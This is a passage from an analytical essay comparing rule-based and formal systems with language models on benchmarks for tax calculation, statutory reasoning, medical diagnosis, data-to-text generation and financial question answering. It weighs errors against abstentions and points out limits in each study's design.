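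A system that kept all three readings of the table could also use their disagreements to tell when to abstain. All three agree that 2 + 3 is 5, but they disagree about 3 + 4. Rocha and colleagues argue more generally that a model can abstain reliably only by identifying what its data leaves undetermined. In their test on a mathematical function, recovering the exact rule settled 56.3% of queries far from the training data, while groups of ordinary networks gave wrong answers to those queries with high confidence.

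### Which guarantees bear on truth

A Hamiltonian neural network has the conservation of energy built in, but Rocha and colleagues note that such a network can conserve energy and still predict the wrong path. A simulated pendulum, for example, can have the right energy at every moment but be in the wrong place. Date grammars, well-typed functions, shift-respecting layers and the equations for lists give the same kind of guarantee. They exclude answers of the wrong form, but not false answers in the right form, which are usually harder to notice.

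A structural guarantee can rule out false answers if the structure expresses something true about the subject that those answers contradict. Using one reader for both images removed the digit shortcuts because a 3 means the same on either side of a plus sign. Tensor Logic with exact 0s and 1s derives true conclusions if its facts and rules are true and it doesn't treat missing entries as false. In both cases, a person had to supply the right structure first. For Kalai's birthday, the only general structure available is the calendar, which rules out six wrong answers and leaves 365 other wrong answers possible.

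## Rule-based and generative systems on the same tasks

A formal guarantee excludes certain errors, but a buyer can't tell from it whether a system will do a job better than a chatbot would. That requires running both on the same task, which researchers have done for tax, medical diagnosis, writing text from data, and financial questions. The results have to include the questions each system left unanswered as well as its errors.

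### Errors and missing answers

Suppose system A answers 40% of the questions people ask and gets 1% of those answers wrong, while system B answers 95% and gets 8% wrong. With these invented figures, 1,000 questions would turn out as follows:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 396 | 874 |
| Wrong | 4 | 76 |
| Unanswered | 600 | 50 |
| Total cost at $10 per missing answer and $20 per wrong one | $6,080 | $2,020 |
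| Total cost at $10 per missing answer and $200 per wrong one | $6,800 | $15,700 |

A gives 4 wrong answers and leaves 600 questions unanswered, while B gives 76 wrong answers and leaves 50 unanswered. A therefore has 72 fewer wrong answers but 550 more missing ones, so B is better unless a wrong answer does more than about 7.6 times (550/72) as much harm as a missing one. A benchmark can't measure how much more harmful a wrong answer is, because that depends on what people do with the answers.

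The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful, but one tax mistake may cost three dollars and another three thousand.

### Calculating tax returns

Tax software relies on "tax engines", conventional programs with hand-coded rules. In *TaxCalcBench*, Bock, Molisee and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do the same calculations unaided. They used 51 fairly simple US federal returns for 2024, supplied every figure the models needed, and worded the prompt so that the models wouldn't refuse. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every checked line right on 32% of the returns, or 52% allowing errors of up to $5 a line.

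Some of the errors were subtle. For a head of household with a taxable income of $26,000, Claude Opus 4 applied the tax brackets and got $2,789. The arithmetic is correct, but people with taxable incomes under $100,000 have to use an official table, which gives $2,792 for any income from $26,000 up to $26,050. (The table evidently applies the brackets to the midpoint, $26,025.) A program that looks up the table can't make this mistake.

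Bock and colleagues give Column Tax's engine a score of 100%, but they didn't measure it independently. They worked at Column Tax and took the returns from the company's own tests of the engine. The expected answers had also been verified with the engine, so its output was almost certain to match them.

The models in that test are now well out of date. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, reran it with newer ones on returns for 2025. They also had models translate the tax forms and instructions into a program, with one function for each calculated box, and used the program to calculate the returns. Two repair methods then ran the program on practice returns with known answers and had the model rewrite faulty code. The table gives the share of returns with every checked line correct, with a range where the two repair methods gave different results:

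| Model | Alone | Alone with web search | Program, first draft | Program after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 85–95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 72.5–92.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | not tested | 62.5% | 85–95% |

Writing a program helped GPT-6 even without repair. But Opus 5.5 did better working alone with web search than with the first draft of its program, and only the repaired program did better than that. The repair stage used correctly completed returns that the models working alone didn't have, so some of the gain from repair may come from the extra examples rather than from the rules.

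The samples also seem to differ. Han and colleagues report using 51 returns, but the percentages fit 50 returns for the models working alone and 40 for the programs. Even if GPT-6 got all ten missing returns wrong, it would have been right on 33 of the other 40, or 82.5%, so the difference in samples can't explain the whole improvement. The researchers don't count refusals separately, so an unfinished return counts as an error.

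A program can also fail on most returns because one rule is wrong. On the 2024 returns, GPT-5.5 made a mistake in the box that calculates the refund, so every return with a refund was wrong. Only 35% of all returns were right after repair with one of the methods.

GPT-6's perfect score doesn't prove that its program is correct either, because the test returns exercise only about 73% of the branches in the tax calculation and leave many special cases untested. Han and colleagues also compared 50 functions from Opus 5.5 with a reference program and found seven that gave different results for some inputs. Opus was wrong in six of these, but the seventh revealed an error in the reference program, which gave qualifying widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of $200,000.

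Unlike TaxCalcBench, *TaxLab*, a benchmark from Columbia University's DAPLab, requires the agent to notice which facts are missing and ask a simulated taxpayer for them. The best agent, Opus 5.5, got every checked field right in 64% of the 55 cases. DAPLab derived the expected returns from 3,142 rules that an accountant had validated. The rule system would therefore also score 100% on this benchmark, but only because, unlike the agents, it receives all the facts.

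### Tax systems that can decline

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tested hybrid systems that can leave a case to a human expert. They used 100 invented cases from SARA, a dataset covering nine sections of US tax law. The dataset's designers had edited those sections to remove ambiguity. The language model either calculated the tax directly or translated the case into Prolog. In some tests it also translated the law. In others, people had already translated the law, and the model saw five similar cases with correct translations. If the Prolog program didn't produce a usable answer within ten seconds, the system declined to answer.

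Jurayj and colleagues also put a price on each outcome. Overstating the tax costs the amount overstated. Understating it costs 20% of the shortfall, but only if the shortfall exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the tax due. Declining costs $270, the average American's expense for filing a return. GPT-5 had the following results per 100 cases:

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Average cost per case |
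|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| Model alone, two answers must agree | 73 | 9 | 18 | $219 |
| Model translates the law and the case | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| People translate the law, model translates the case | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |
| The same, two answers must agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29 |

The second and fourth methods both made nine errors, but the fourth declined far fewer cases and cost much less. Its errors were also small, averaging about $25 each, compared with about $1,250 when the model was used alone. The five declined cases account for $1,350 of the fourth method's total cost of $1,578, and the nine errors account for the remaining $228.

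Requiring two answers to agree reduced the hybrid's errors from nine to six but made it more expensive. The six errors cost $228 in total, the same as the nine, so the check saved nothing on errors and added five refusals at $270 each. An error can cost nothing because the formula ignores small understatements, which is generous to the taxpayer.

One combination of methods, using the older model GPT-4.1, made no errors, but it declined 53 of the 100 cases and cost $143 per case, about nine times as much as the cheapest system. It prevented hallucination in the weak sense, but by this measure it was a much worse purchase than a system that made nine mostly trivial mistakes.

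These costs are uncertain, because a few large errors can dominate an average. The 90% interval for GPT-5 working alone is $299 plus or minus $288. The best hybrid also had an advantage, because the dataset's designers had used the same Prolog version of the law to calculate the correct answers. *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020), which introduced the dataset, acknowledges that writing such rules takes experts and that small mistakes can cause "catastrophic failure".

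*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) removed this advantage by making newer models translate the law themselves. On 35 difficult SARA cases, GPT-5.1 was right 16% of the time when it answered directly and 44% when it wrote Prolog. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse with Prolog, falling from 41% to 22%. Writing Prolog led to more abstentions and fewer wrong answers than answering directly.

They also tested airline baggage fees, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6% both when answering directly and when using Prolog. Its score rose to 86% when the prompt included worked examples in Prolog. The direct prompt had no worked examples, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the formal language. Developers have also since replaced these models.

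### Diagnosing difficult cases

DXplain, an expert system that Massachusetts General Hospital has developed since the 1980s, ranks possible diagnoses using stored links between more than 2,680 diseases and 6,100 clinical findings. Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues compared it with ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 in the first half of 2024 (*Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, 2025). They used 36 difficult cases that, as far as they knew, nobody had published, so the chatbots were unlikely to have seen them in training.

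Each system listed 25 diagnoses per case. With laboratory results, DXplain's list included the right diagnosis in 26 cases, ChatGPT-4's in 23 and Gemini's in 21. Without laboratory results, the figures were 20, 15 and 14. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The test measures missed diagnoses, not false statements. Even a list that included the right diagnosis contained 24 others, and no system could abstain. DXplain doesn't test premise 2 either, because it weighs evidence instead of deducing a diagnosis.

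DXplain also had more human help. It accepts only terms from its own vocabulary, so six physicians marked the relevant findings in the case descriptions and two members of the DXplain team converted them into those terms. The chatbots received the original text. None of these eight people knew the diagnoses, but they did the translation assumed in premise 4. Feldman and colleagues work at the laboratory that developed DXplain, which is another reason to be cautious about a small lead.

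In nine cases, DXplain did not list the right diagnosis under any of the test conditions, although all 36 diseases were in its knowledge base. In one, the disease's profile lacked a relevant antibody finding. In another, the system gave too much weight to the three weeks that a patient with a torn aorta had been in pain. Both are failures of premise 3. In other cases, the patient had only vague symptoms, and DXplain ranked common diseases above the patient's rare one.

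At least one of the chatbots found the right diagnosis in six of these nine cases. Together the three systems therefore found 33 of the 36, but a doctor who combined their lists might have to consider up to 75 diagnoses.

The chatbot results may depend heavily on the prompt. Feldman and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4 for at least 25 diagnoses per case, and the correct one was among the first five in 36% of cases. They cite a study by Rutledge in which the correct diagnosis was among the model's first six suggestions in 61% of the same cases. One extra suggestion is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Both chatbots are also obsolete, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones.

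### Writing text from data

A data-to-text system turns stored facts into sentences. It might turn the triples (Chopin, birthplace, Poland) and (Chopin, birth year, 1810) into "Chopin was born in 1810 in Poland". Any claim in the output that the triples don't support is a hallucination in the second sense.

Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, had language models write rule-based Python programs for this task, then test and revise them. The finished programs average 168 lines and run without a language model. Six experts compared their output with that of BART, an older neural network trained on human-written examples, and Llama 3.3, a language model that received only instructions. The table shows the share of 100 texts from each system that had a given fault:

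| Fault | BART | Llama 3.3 | Rule-based programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported facts | 40% | 5% | 0% |
| Minor hallucinations, such as misspelt names | 22% | 7% | 0% |
| Missing facts | 25% | 6% | 6% |
| Grammar errors or awkward wording | 20% | 22% | 19% |

The rule-based programs produced no hallucinations in this sample, and their text was not noticeably less fluent. But a system that hallucinates in 3% of its texts would have about a 5% chance of producing 100 texts without a hallucination. A language model judging the full test set found unsupported facts in 2.9% of the programs' texts and 4.4% of Llama's. Llama's disadvantage may therefore be smaller than it appears in the human ratings, and Llama is no longer a leading model.

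The programs did worse on unfamiliar data. They handle only the relations they were written for, and some crashed when dates came in a new format. On a separate set of factual triples, the automatic judge rated 98% of Llama's texts grammatical but only 73% of the programs'. Lango and Dušek don't report how many inputs produced no text, so these figures mix errors with gaps in coverage.

When names in the triples were swapped to make the facts false, the judge found unsupported facts in 21% of Llama's texts and 7% of the programs'. Llama's rate may be higher because it replaced some of the false facts with true ones from its training. That breaks the instruction to report the data, though a person who wanted accurate information might prefer it.

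*Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (2025) describes an earlier system whose rules also came from a language model. The system produced fewer minor hallucinations than the neural systems it was compared with, but evaluators still found several hallucinations in its output. Faults in the output of such systems can be quick to fix. When Lango and Dušek asked two software engineers to fix the missing facts in their programs' output, almost every correction took under five minutes.

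Rule-based systems have also matched neural networks on fluency before. In *Non-neural Models Matter* (2022), human raters judged different ways of referring to people and things in a text. A simple rule-based method did about as well as neural ones on familiar data and somewhat better on unfamiliar data, though few of the differences were statistically significant.

### Answering financial questions

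Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2025), in *VERAFI*, report a much larger improvement from a system that answers questions about company accounts. The two researchers, who work at Amazon Web Services, added components in stages:

| System | Factually correct |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 with retrieved passages | 52.4% |
| The same model as an agent with a calculator, Python and web search | 90.4% |
| The same agent with formally stated financial rules | 94.7% |

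Only 4.3 of the 42.3 percentage points gained came with the rules, and the other 38 came with the agent and its tools. Akinfaderin and Subramanian don't state the number of questions, but their retrieval scores are all consistent with 21. If they used the same questions throughout, 4.3 points is about one question.

The system formalises accounting requirements by the same method as Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, but only adds the resulting rules to the prompt as guidance. The prompt printed in the paper appears to include only the English versions of the rules. No solver enforces them, so the agent can ignore them, and premise 2 doesn't apply to its answers.

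Such guidance can still help. For example, one rule defines return on assets as net income divided by average total assets. If a company earned $12 million while its assets grew from $100 million to $140 million, the rule gives a return of 10%, whereas using year-end assets gives 8.6%. Stating the definition in the prompt makes clear which answer the user wants, and a plain-English definition would do the same.

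The calculator and Python are themselves formal systems, and may account for much of the 38-point gain. But the agent gained web search at the same time. Retrieval had found the relevant documents for only about two thirds of the questions, so the web search probably supplied some of the answers. The experiment can't separate these effects. It also doesn't count refusals, though a separate completeness score was 96.4% both with and without the rules. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, graded the answers, and both models are now out of date.

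### How far the choice of tasks explains the results

The rules did best where a rule also defines the correct answer. The law and the official tables determine a person's tax, and a sentence about Chopin is faithful if it matches the stored triples. Diagnosis has no such rule, and DXplain's lead in it could be due to chance. Dou and colleagues also tested immigration appeals, in which officials weigh several criteria. GPT-5.1 scored 71.5 out of 100 when it answered directly and at best 65.9 with Prolog, but with only 28 cases this difference could also be due to chance.

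Their questions on housing law are an apparent exception. GPT-5.1 scored 18 when it answered directly and 47 with Prolog and worked examples. But random guessing would score about 50 on these yes-or-no questions, so the higher score doesn't show that the model could apply the law. The direct score is far below chance, probably because the researchers' selection of hard questions favoured ones that models tend to get wrong.

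The choice of tasks therefore explains a good deal of the results. Han and colleagues chose tax forms because they are closer to software than statutes are. Jurayj and colleagues used laws without ambiguities, and Lango and Dušek started from data already in formal terms. These choices satisfy much of premises 4 and 5 in advance. The scores also don't include the cost of writing the rules. According to Han and colleagues, the US government's free filing system, Direct File, cost at least $16 million and took more than two years to build.

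GPT-6 did better on the same kind of return when it wrote a program first, even before any repair, and the choice of tasks doesn't explain this improvement. This is good evidence that a formal program helps a strong model apply fixed rules to known facts.

None of these studies took a random sample of the questions people bring to a tax adviser, a doctor or an analyst and counted how many a rule-based system could answer. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* tests language models on 193 tax questions and uses another model to grade the answers. Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 77.6%, taking about 29 minutes and costing about $13 per question. The benchmark doesn't include a rule engine, so it can't show how many of the questions a rule engine could answer or how many of the model's errors it would avoid.
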